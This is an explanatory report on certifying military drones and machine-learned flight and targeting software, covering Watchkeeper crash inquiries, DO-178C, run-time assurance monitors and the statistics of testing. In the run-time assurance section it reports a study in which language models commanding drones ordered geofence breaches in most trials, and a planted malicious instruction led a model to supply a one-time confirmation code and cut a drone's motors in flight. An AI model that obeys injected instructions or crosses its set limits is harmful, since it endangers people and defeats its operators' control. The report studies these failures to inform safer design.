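Watchkeeper is an unarmed army surveillance drone that weighs up to 500 kg. The French company Thales won the contract in 2005, and the Israeli company Elbit designed the aircraft. The army was due to start using it in 2010, but it was long delayed, partly because of software certification. The most detailed account of its approval is in the Defence Safety Authority's accident inquiry, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019).

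Watchkeeper's makers had done most of the design and testing before the Military Aviation Authority introduced its certification process, so the project team matched existing reports to a list of requirements. Elbit had designed the aircraft partly to the first edition of STANAG 4671, but the team and the authority had not agreed a standard at the outset.

This exercise, which was never meant to produce a type certificate, ended in September 2013 with a statement of "Limited Assurance", the second lowest of four grades. A design gets this grade if it fails to comply in significant ways or if the authority became involved too late to check it properly. The authority based Watchkeeper's grade on the available evidence and its own level of involvement.

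The authority said that nobody had rigorously and independently evaluated some of the software and electronics, including the monitor in the computer that flies the aircraft. It recommended that the project team understand this risk, reduce it and explain it to the officers responsible. The recommendation on the monitor was still open on 10 February 2014, and the army received the drone's release to service two weeks later. The drone went to Afghanistan that August. In September 2016 the project team still listed the computer's independent evaluation as unfinished.

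Part of the trouble was that the authority issued "recommendations", which in some cases the project team only had to consider. The authority now issues "actions" instead, which a team must complete either before it gets a certificate or by a fixed date afterwards.

### Five losses in four years

Five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. All five losses came after the release to service, but most of the aircraft were not flying under it. Flights from West Wales Airport, where Thales and its partners tested the drone, used separate test permits. Only WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down, where the army was flying the released version. The official findings on the first four losses are as follows:

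| Drone and date | Flying under | Main cause | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WK031, 16 October 2014 | Test permit | Software registered a landing while the drone was still in the air | The crew had overridden the automatic aborts |
| WK006, 2 November 2015 | Release to service | A false landing signal again | The manual wrongly called the drone "all-weather" |
| WK042, 3 February 2017 | Test permit | A stall after blocked sensors gave a false airspeed | The weather was within the permit's limits |
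| WK043, 24 March 2017 | Test permit | A computer failure | Inadequate training contributed |

WK031's civilian contractor crew worried that the laser altimeter would misread the wet runway and make the drone abandon a good approach. According to FlightGlobal, they selected a "master override", which removed the protection of every automatic abort, not just the one that concerned them. In turbulence near the ground, the drone's software wrongly registered that the wheels had touched the runway. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* describes how the drone then pitched down into the ground.

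A year later the same kind of signal caused the crash that destroyed WK006, the subject of the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016). The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the drone's nosewheel switch served only to stop the radar and laser from transmitting on the ground. The Authority's head, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, wrote that flying with the flawed logic still carried "an undefined safety risk" unless someone could rule out other conditions that would produce a false landing signal. He also said that describing the drone as all-weather had probably led operators to expect too much of it.

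The loss of WK042 is the most instructive, because its crew was flying within the approved weather limits. Thales was testing a de-icing system over Cardigan Bay, so the drone spent a long time in cloud and rain. Water blocked both its pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air. The computer calculates airspeed by subtracting the surrounding air pressure from the pressure in the probe. If water traps air in the probe, the pressure there stays constant, so the calculated speed rises when the drone climbs and falls when it descends, whatever its real speed.

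The flight software responded to these false speeds by changing the throttle and the pitch. For about ten minutes the drone pitched up and down, roughly once every 27 seconds. Its stall protection activated repeatedly, and the inquiry found that it responded correctly to the false data it received. Eventually the drone was flying too slowly to stay up, while the computer registered a much higher speed. The drone stalled and spun into the sea.

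The designers had assumed that both probes were very unlikely to block at once, and had used two different types to make this even less likely. But both probes were flying through the same cloud. Two flight computers that share a power supply have the same weakness, although here the shared cause was outside the aircraft. The permit advised crews to consider leaving rain heavier than 8 mm an hour if the probes malfunctioned, but the recorded rain never exceeded 5 mm an hour.

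The crew could choose Watchkeeper's route, but they could not take over to keep it in the air. On most aircraft, a pilot who distrusts the airspeed reading can switch off the autopilot, hold the nose level and set a safe power. Watchkeeper has no manual mode, unlike Elbit's Hermes 450 drone. Watchkeeper also accepts no commands from the ground while its stall protection is working.

Earlier flights had shown signs of the fault. In July 2012, before the army's release to service, a Watchkeeper kept levelling off as it climbed, and the inquiry later traced this to a blocked probe. On another flight, in January 2016, both probes gave bad readings and the computer kept some that it should have rejected. Investigators asked why and learned that the software had extra conditions that Thales did not know about. Thales, which had prime responsibility for the design, had described this logic incompletely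 in its technical note for the safety case.

WK043 crashed seven weeks after WK042, in fair weather and about 20 minutes into a training flight. The Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says the Defence Safety Authority's inquiry, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. A fifth drone, WK050, crashed at West Wales in June 2018. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a report on that crash, redacted to protect relations with allies and the contractor's commercial interests.

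Software or computers were therefore central to all four losses in the table. Weather set off one and may have helped to cause another, and crew action or training made two more likely. But it would be unfair to treat the crews as a separate cause, because Watchkeeper's emergency and reference cards ran to 265 pages, against 80 for the army's Wildcat helicopter, and frequent warnings distracted the crews. They also could not be expected to correct the drone when, as the head of the Defence Safety Authority concluded, neither Thales nor the ministry fully understood how it worked.

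A type certificate might not have prevented these crashes. The WK042 inquiry found that the authority's approval schemes had been used properly, and it did not count changes to the certification rules as a factor. Independent evaluators might also have missed the landing fault. But the authority had identified weak evidence about the flight computer before the army started flying, and that computer was then involved in repeated losses, so Watchkeeper is stronger evidence for finishing the assessment than for skipping it.

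It is also too early to judge by comparison whether certification has made Protector safer, because the aircraft has flown operational missions only since about late 2025.

### Other countries' approaches

American military engineers start from MIL-HDBK-516C, a Department of Defense handbook of airworthiness criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They choose the criteria that apply to a design and tailor them. The handbook has a chapter on armament, so the airworthiness assessment covers carrying and releasing weapons safely, which STANAG 4671 leaves out.

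The European Defence Agency publishes model rules, the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which each country can adopt into its own system, but it does not issue certificates. The Netherlands has adopted the rules, and its own military authority makes the decisions. Britain also based its 2016 certification rules on them, according to the Defence Safety Authority. The common rules make it easier for one country to understand another's certificate, but each country still decides which drones need one.

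### The danger of a crash and the danger of a weapon

Captain Joe Dransfield of the Royal Navy, whose team at the Military Aviation Authority oversees Britain's military aircraft, argues for lighter rules for drones in *Drone Regulations* (2026). He writes that drones have changed the war in Ukraine and are developing so fast that a slow regulator would hold back the armed forces. Drones also have no one on board who could be killed. The authority therefore "deliberately moved away from a 'crewed aviation' approach" and wrote separate rules proportionate to the risk.

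The numbers support Dransfield, since a process that took 11 years for Protector would make no sense for a quadcopter that will be obsolete in two, and a soldier without a drone may have to scout in person. Watchkeeper's record also supports part of the argument. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) quotes the ministry as saying that neither of that year's crashes injured anyone. Both drones came down in the sea, and WK042 was inside an area reserved for dangerous flying. Restricting where a drone flies can protect the public even when the drone is unreliable. This works less well when people live near the airfield, and another Watchkeeper came down near a primary school.

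The objection is that impact energy is the wrong measure of danger for a weapon. Half a kilogram of TNT releases about 2.1 million joules, nearly 3,000 times the impact energy of a 4 kg drone at 19 metres per second. Only a little of that energy would reach any one person, but the comparison shows that a drone's weight and speed are a poor guide to the harm it can do once it is armed. A small attack drone that flies over a battlefield may not need a certificate, although it is far more likely to kill a civilian than an unarmed cargo drone that flies over towns and may need one.

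RA 1600 does not require anyone to examine a drone's target recognition software before the drone is approved, though the regulator can answer, as NATO does for its codes, that other approvals deal with the weapon. Moving armed quadcopters into the Certified category would not solve the problem, because a type certificate does not cover that software.

It would be better to decide how much scrutiny a drone needs by what it does. The Special Purpose Clearance already works this way, since it applies to any armed drone below the Certified category, whatever its weight. For drones that attack when the pilot cannot intervene, the authority could also ask what evidence shows that the software recognises its targets, and in what conditions. Armed autonomous drones would then take longer to approve, and the authority would need staff who can judge the evidence, but camera drones could still get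 their letters in 60 working days.

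## Approving flight and targeting software that learns from data

Aviation's usual way of checking software cannot show that a program recognises its targets. Most certified aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It assumes that people write down what a program should do and then write code to match. Developers of target recognition software often instead collect thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the software until it labels them correctly, so nobody writes down how to tell a rocket launcher from a timber lorry. Some software for landing and for avoiding other aircraft now learns the same way.

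### How DO-178C checks ordinary software

Suppose a drone needs software to detect that it has landed. The developers might require it to report a landing only when the wheel switch is closed and the altimeter reads below one metre. They break this into more detailed requirements, write the code, and record which lines implement each requirement. Reviewers check each step. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which engineers call structural coverage. If no test runs part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

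The design assurance level determines how much of this the developers must do:

| Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Every condition, showing that each can change the result by itself |
| B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | 62 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | No coverage requirement |

For the landing rule, one test with the drone on the ground is enough for level C because it runs every statement. Level B also needs a test in which the software correctly determines that the drone has not landed. Level A needs at least three tests, to show that the result changes when only the switch changes and when only the height changes.

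None of these objectives is a failure rate, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes that omission as intentional. The process works only as well as the requirements. If the developers had required only a closed wheel switch to register a landing, the code could pass every test and still register one when turbulence jolted the switch.

### Where this fails for a vehicle detector

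Suppose the drone over the wooded road finds vehicles with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and changes the weights to reduce the errors. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes several points at which the usual checks do not work for such software.

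The requirement "detect vehicles" is hard to test because it doesn't specify whether to count a burnt-out lorry, a trailer with nothing to pull it, or a launcher with only its back end showing under the trees. Developers can settle such cases one by one, but they cannot write a rule about pixels that covers every vehicle from every angle in every light. They therefore train a network on labelled images, which in practice serve as the requirement.

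The next step, tracing the requirement to the code, also fails. A reviewer of the landing software can point to the line that checks the altimeter, but no weight in the network stands for "has a launch rail". If all the launchers in the training images stood on mud and all the lorries on tarmac, the network may have learned to recognise mud. A reviewer would not discover this by reading the weights and would have no faulty line to correct.

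Test coverage is also uninformative for a neural network. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, so testers can see which paths they still need to check. A network puts every image through essentially the same calculation. A single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. That test could be one photograph of a tank in sunshine, which would not show how the network handles a lorry in fog.

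Engineers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the drone's much smaller one. The conversion can introduce small differences in the calculation, which could change the network's answer for a borderline image. Test results from the original network may therefore not hold for the version on the drone.

DO-178C still works for the code that performs a neural network's multiplications. However, a team could develop that code to level A and have it run correctly while the network's output is still wrong. Once training has fixed its weights, a network that mistakes a particular picture of a lorry for a launcher will do so every time.

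Airworthiness codes don't fill this gap. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes the relevant paragraphs of CS-23 as inadequate for learned software. CS-23 is the civil code on which STANAG 4671 is based.

### The British notice of October 2025

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, treats AI in principle like any other way of building a system, so developers must supply enough evidence for the level of risk. But it accepts that it cannot yet prescribe how to solve the problems with requirements and verification "without architectural mitigation". Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the aircraft so that a mistake by the network does little harm.

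For early uses, the authority recommends training the network on large, high-quality datasets, then freezing it so that it stops learning before it is installed. Developers should define the conditions in which it will operate (its operational design domain). For the vehicle detector, these might be daylight, no snow, temperate woodland and a height of 500 to 3,000 metres. Developers can also surround the network with safety monitors built by conventional methods.

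If the network stops learning before the drone enters service, the drone operates with the same software that engineers assessed. If it kept learning in service, the drone's behaviour after ten weeks might differ from its behaviour in trials. The authority expects significant challenges in certifying safety-related software that learns in service until engineers better understand how to assure it.

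The authority also concludes that testing a system in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible, and that such testing could not replace proper development assurance. It makes the same point about complex conventional electronics. But developers of conventional software can rely on reviews and on tracing requirements to code, and these steps fail for a neural network. The authority therefore wants applicants to acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously, to limit the consequences, and to keep looking for evidence against their own safety case while the system is in service.

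For drones without a type certificate, possible remedies for weak evidence on adaptive software include "safety net" designs, manual overrides and kill switches. Overrides and kill switches normally need a working data link, so they help least when an enemy is jamming the drone.

Where AI replaces a person, the authority suggests it may be enough to show that overall performance is at least as good as before. That is a sensible test, but to apply it to target recognition, somebody would first have to measure how often trained crews mistake lorries for launchers.

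All this is guidance, and it covers safety-related software that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. That includes a network that steers the drone to follow a vehicle, but probably not one that only labels the vehicle for a weapon operator. The authority suggests that the guidance's principles may be useful more widely, and the defence ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, applies separately.

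### The standard still in draft

The Military Aviation Authority refers developers to methods that include an unfinished standard, known as ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 by the American body SAE International. Their joint committee has been working since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, after which the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December.

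The draft standard sets out a "W-shaped" development process. Engineers usually draw development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In 2020, a project by the EU regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V for software that learns from data, and the draft adds a second V for the learning.

For the vehicle detector, the developers would first define what the network must do and in what conditions. They would write requirements for the data, such as how many images of each vehicle they need in rain, at dusk or partly behind trees. They would divide the images into separate sets for training, adjustment and final testing. After training, they would check the network on images it had not seen. They would then convert it for the drone's computer, check that the conversion had not degraded it, and test the whole system. DO-178C would still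 apply to the ordinary software.

This gives reviewers something to inspect. They can't find the mud problem in the weights, but if they think to check for it, they can see that every launcher in the dataset stands on mud and ask for more images. The FAA, the American civil regulator, has a related concern that the draft concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished network. It wants applicants to measure properties such as the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the image and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The FAA seems right about this, since even a perfect record of how a team trained its network would not show how the network responds to a tarpaulin.

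The first issue will apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only to networks that learn from labelled examples, do not change in service, and need no higher level than C. It leaves out information security, human factors, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for instance by flying thousands of simulated dogfights. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

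### Europe's civil rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The rules are general, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The AI Act's timetable has slipped too. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that mainly allowed more time, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026).

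In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal would at first limit how critical a learned system could be and ban it from learning in service. The proposal also classifies AI by its authority. Level 1 software assists people, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention. Within Level 3, people can override the software at 3A but not at 3B. A drone with a human on the loop would be roughly 3A, and one that attacks without a link to its operator would be 3B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve anything at 3A before 2035 or at 3B before 2050.

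EASA's concept papers give more detailed guidance. The latest, Proposed Issue 03, is the first to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong.

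The civil rules and guidance do not bind air forces, because the AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use and EASA does not regulate military aircraft. They still matter because the Military Aviation Authority has little other guidance to offer developers and refers them to EASA's roadmap and concept paper.

### What learned software has achieved so far

The highest assurance level in the published results is C, for a network that classifies runway signs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown such software to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to that level, though the demonstration did not result in a certificate.

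Collins Aerospace has got further with a regulator, but with software at level D. Its network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The company chose this function because a pilot can ignore bad advice. It gave the FAA details of the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the company and the agency agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. Paul, Prince and colleagues have tried a different approach for the FAA, on a system that helps line up an aircraft with the runway. They argue that the system has certain broad properties and look for ways AI could undermine that argument.

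Runway signs are easier for a neural network to recognise than rocket launchers. Airports make the signs to a standard pattern and put them where pilots will see them, whereas a launcher's crew will try to disguise it.

Pai uses a sign detector to show how to turn a safety target into a requirement for a network. A fixed network's probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the images it gets wrong. This probability depends on the surroundings as well as the network, so it would rise in a region where more lorries have tarpaulins.

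Pai's example is a system that warns pilots who are about to taxi past a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning without the crew noticing is a minor failure, which is allowed up to once per thousand flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree to derive from this a limit of two missed detections in 10,000. The network gets 12 images of each sign as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

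If misses were independent and one detection were enough, the network could miss 49 per cent of individual images and still meet the target. If the system needed six detections, the network could miss only about 12 per cent. But misses are not independent, because fog that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the other eleven. The network would therefore have to miss a much smaller share of images than either figure.

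Requiring more detections reduces false alarms but increases misses. A false alarm would make a taxiing airliner stop unnecessarily, but it could lead an armed drone to hit a timber lorry with a missile, so the drone's developers would want a high threshold even if some launchers escaped. They would also need a limit on how often the drone may attack the wrong vehicle, which the NATO codes do not set.

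Under STANAG 4671, a network without redundancy whose failure could cause a deadly crash would need assurance level B, which the first issue of ED-324 will not cover. Yet under the same standard, a network that picks targets could be at level E, which requires no assurance. If an authority instead graded the targeting network by the people it could kill, the network would need a higher level than any learned component in these examples has reached.

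### Run-time assurance

Engineers can use software that nobody can fully assure by putting something simpler in charge of it. They call this run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269 is the standard practice for aircraft. A complex function, such as a learned route planner, flies the drone while a monitor checks whether the drone is about to cross a set limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that flies to a holding point.

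Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, or geofence. The monitor must allow enough room for the drone to turn, whatever the planner's reason for taking that course. The position reading may be wrong by 10 metres, the drone covers 30 metres in the second that the switch takes to act, and a turn at 30 degrees of bank carries it about 160 metres further forward. In still air, the switch must therefore begin about 200 metres before the boundary. A tailwind of 10 metres per second raises this distance to about 300 metres, because the drone approaches faster and drifts during the turn.

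The calculation is short and uses only measurable quantities, so developers can write complete requirements for the monitor and build it under DO-178C to a high level. Nobody then needs to understand how the planner works to ensure that the boundary is enforced.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested a related design in which large language models commanded drones, nearly always in simulation. In 110 trials involving a geofence breach, the models declined to send the drone across in 48 and ordered it across in the other 62. The server between the model and the drone rejected all of those orders, and no drone left its area.

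Another safeguard, a confirmation step, failed. Before carrying out a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server required the model to return a one-time code. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, the model returned the code and cut the motors in flight. The geofence worked because the model could not change or influence it, whereas the confirmation step relied on the model it was meant to restrain.

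Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that their prototype does not meet ASTM F3269. Its monitor mostly refuses commands instead of handing control to a fallback, and they did not develop it to an assurance level. In testing, they also found faults in the safety checks, including one that could have hidden a geofence breach. The standard requires developers to assure the monitor because even simple software can be wrong.

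A monitor also depends on its sensors, as Watchkeeper's stall protection did when its airspeed reading was wrong. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could lead a drone across its geofence while the monitor calculated that the drone was well inside.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a different kind of safeguard, which corrects a neural network's mistakes in advance. They worked on simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. Even a much reduced version of the table takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store the same advice in far less space, but with some errors.

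Christensen and colleagues compared their network with the table in every situation and recorded the ones it got wrong in a small list of exceptions. The aircraft's computer would check the list first and use the network only if the situation was not there. Their best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the table, and the list corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It matches the table at every point, but this does not by itself prove anything about situations between the points.

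### No simple monitor for a lawful target

The collision-avoidance method works because engineers already have a complete list of right answers. Nobody has such a list for pictures of vehicles, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10 to the power of 24,000 forms.

Run-time assurance looks more promising at first, since three of its four parts would be easy to build for a weapon:

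| Part | Staying inside a geofence | Attacking only lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Learned route planner | Learned vehicle detector |
| Monitor | Compares position, speed and wind with the boundary | Would have to judge whether the target is lawful |
| Switch | Takes control from the planner | Blocks the command to fire |
| Fallback | Fly to a holding point | Do not fire |

The fallback for targeting software is simpler than the one for flight software, because a drone can nearly always hold its fire but cannot just stop flying. Wrongly holding fire could let a launcher hit a friendly town, but for people near the target it is usually safer than wrongly firing.

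The monitor is the difficult part for targeting software. A satellite receiver can measure whether an aircraft is inside a boundary. Whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends on what it is, what people are doing with it and who is nearby, and no sensor measures any of these directly. A monitor that could reliably tell a launcher from a lorry would itself be the target recognition system the developers wanted, and they would have the same trouble assuring it.

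A second network could check the first. Suppose each mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one lorry in 10,000. But if a fifth of the first network's mistakes involve tarpaulins that always cause the second to make the same mistake, both will be wrong about at least one lorry in 500. A second network that used radar or heat instead of ordinary images would probably share fewer weaknesses with the first, but it would still be software that learns from data.

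Another kind of monitor blocks the attack if an image looks unlike anything in the training data. This would help with snow or a badly damaged camera, but it might not help with the timber lorry, because the monitor could classify that image as an ordinary picture of a launcher.

Some targets have a simple physical signature. A drone that searches for air-defence radars can compare the frequency and pulse pattern of a signal with a stored list, and engineers can write and test that comparison like any other code. This makes it much easier to show that the drone will attack only a certain type of radar, but the comparison does not show whether the radar is beside a hospital.

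A monitor can also enforce limits that a commander sets in advance, such as an area, a time window, a maximum number of attacks and a minimum distance from known buildings. Engineers can assure these limits as well as they can assure a geofence, and the limits reduce the harm a bad detector can do. On the wooded road, a monitor might block any attack within 300 metres of the village or after dark. But if the detector mistook the timber lorry for a target at noon, 400 metres from the village, these limits would not prevent the attack.

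## How much testing can prove

No simple monitor can judge whether a target is lawful, so most of the evidence that an armed drone's vehicle detector is reliable has to come from trials. Testers show the detector lorries and launchers and count its mistakes. The rarer a mistake has to be, the more trials testers need to show that it is.

### What a run without mistakes proves

Suppose a detector mistakes a fraction p of ordinary lorries for launchers. The chance that it gets one lorry right is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that one result tells the testers nothing about the next, the chance of getting n lorries right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians then ask how large p could be before such a clean run became unlikely. They usually count anything below 5 per cent as unlikely, so they solve:

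(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 100 trials without a mistake, the 95 per cent upper limit on the mistake rate is about 3 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, even zero. But a detector with a rate above 3 per cent would have less than a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials.

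| Mistake rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed if one mistake occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Good detectors can also fail the error-free test. A detector that wrongly flags one lorry in 200 has half the error rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need either a much better detector or a longer test that tolerates a few mistakes.

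The same formula applies to flying hours. To show that catastrophic failures happen less than once per million hours, the NATO target for a single cause, a fleet would have to fly about three million hours without a catastrophic failure. Ten aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years. Engineers can instead calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts.

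### Why most alarms can be false

When real targets are rare, a detector with a low error rate can still flag mostly wrong objects. Suppose a drone's detector scans 1,000 objects, of which 10 are launchers. It finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. On average it will flag 9.5 launchers and 19.8 other objects, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

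A test range can hide this problem, because testers often use similar numbers of targets and other vehicles. Here is the same detector in both settings:

| | In the field | On a test range |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 10 | 500 |
| Other objects | 990 | 500 |
| Launchers correctly flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 98.0% | 96.5% |
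| Share of alarms that are real | 32% | 98% |

By the usual measure, the detector is slightly more accurate in the field than on the range because it correctly ignores so many lorries. But its alarms are far less reliable, so it matters which figure a supplier quotes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of real targets found). Precision measured on the range would be badly misleading here unless testers recalculated it for the mix of vehicles the drone will meet in the field.

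For nine in ten alarms to be real in the field, the developers would have to cut the share of ordinary vehicles wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. To confirm that rate, they would have to test the system on nearly 3,000 ordinary vehicles without a single wrong flag. An operator could reject some of the false alarms, but only with enough time and a clear enough picture to tell them from real ones.

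### Trials that count for less than they seem

All these figures assume that trials are independent and that they resemble what the drone will meet in use. Neither is easy to arrange.

Suppose testers take 30 frames of each of ten lorries, and the detector makes no mistakes. If the 300 images counted as separate trials, they would be enough to rule out a 1 per cent mistake rate. But if the detector always gives the same answer for the same lorry, there are only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26 per cent. In practice the frames will differ a little, so the correct limit lies between the two. Flying past the same parked vehicles every morning for a month has the same weakness. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that repeating identical conditions reveals something about how much a system's behaviour varies, but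 not how it behaves in other conditions.

Independent trials can also mislead if they leave out something common in the field. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 lorries without a tarpaulin, but one in five with one. If no lorry on the test range has a tarpaulin, the detector has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a mistake. In a district where a tenth of the lorries have tarpaulins, its overall mistake rate would be about 2.1 per cent, roughly twice the limit that the test seemed to confirm. A sample with the right share of tarpaulins would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but whoever designed the test would have had to know that tarpaulins mattered.

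The Department of Defense lists many factors that might matter, including weather, light, terrain, vegetation, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Just 15 factors with five settings each give about 30 billion. Testers can instead cover every pair of settings, which takes only a few dozen runs for those 15 factors. This works if most faults depend on one or two factors, but it could easily miss a mistake that occurs only when a lorry has a tarpaulin, stands half behind trees and casts a long evening shadow.

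Sensors also deteriorate. Testers usually fly with a clean, correctly aligned camera, while a drone in its third month at the front may have a scratched lens or a faulty heat sensor. Training images from undamaged cameras may not prepare the network for this.

Published research on robust image recognition is a poor guide to how much performance drops in such conditions. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers often test vision systems against small, mathematically limited changes to an image. In practice, images change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene. A network that resists tiny changes to thousands of pixels may still fail when someone covers a lorry with a net. A buyer would need measurements of the particular detector, with its own camera, in each of these conditions.

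An enemy makes prediction even harder. A test measures the detector's performance on a particular mix of scenes, and the enemy can change that mix, so a detector that passed may perform differently with the same software. If a plywood launcher reliably attracts missiles, the enemy will build more of them and could park them beside things the drone's owners would not want to hit.

### How American testers are told to respond

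Two kinds of military testing address these problems. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, testers check whether the system works for its users in realistic conditions. The September 2025 guidebook gives advice on developmental testing of autonomous systems, and a companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), does the same for AI more broadly. The manual on operational testing sets out what test organisations must do, but as issued in December 2024 it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, for which the department did not consider test procedures mature enough.

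In one of the manual's most useful rules, the Department of Defense requires an independent set of test images that the developers never see. Developers share another set with testers so that both can measure the network in the same way. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the network performs when conditions change, and it should grow over time. Without it, developers could keep adjusting the network until it passed, and the result would show only that the network worked on the images they had already seen.

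For the wider range of conditions, the guidebook recommends alternating between simulation and live trials. Simulators can run the drone's software through huge numbers of situations, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage. Live trials cover far fewer situations but include real weather, sensors and crew mistakes. Testers repeat some of the simulated situations live and check whether the results match, both on average and in how much they vary. If they do, the testers have some reason to trust the simulator in situations they cannot stage live.

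In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail, for instance by disguising vehicles, jamming the link or corrupting the data the network learns from. This finds weaknesses much faster than random trials do, but it does not yield a failure rate, because the team chooses the hardest cases it can think of. If the team finds no failures, the drone may be sound, or the team may have missed its weaknesses. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assumptions about adversaries may not fully represent real threats.

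Some problems are easier to find by analysis than by testing. In system-theoretic process analysis, experts map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. For the drone over the wooded road, the analysis would include a cancellation that arrives after 21 seconds instead of 19, even if every component had worked as designed.

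The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on a drone flown by a neural network. The drone had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before its test flights, a team applied this analysis and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. The team found that the software that kept the drone within its flight limits was inadequate, that some handovers between the network and people were ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might have been unsafe.

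This is strong evidence that an aircraft can satisfy its required safety processes and still have serious problems when software flies it. It is weaker evidence about how often those problems would have caused accidents, because the method does not produce probabilities and its results depend on the skill of the people using it. The case also supports careful approval before flight, since the team found the problems without endangering anybody.

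### What other evidence can add

Defenders of certification can fairly object that nobody relies on live trials alone. Engineers approve a wing after a modest number of load tests because they understand the physics well enough to predict how it will behave at loads between those they tested. If simulation, analysis and experience in service let them predict how autonomous functions will behave between tested conditions, testers may need far fewer than 299 or 2,995 live trials.

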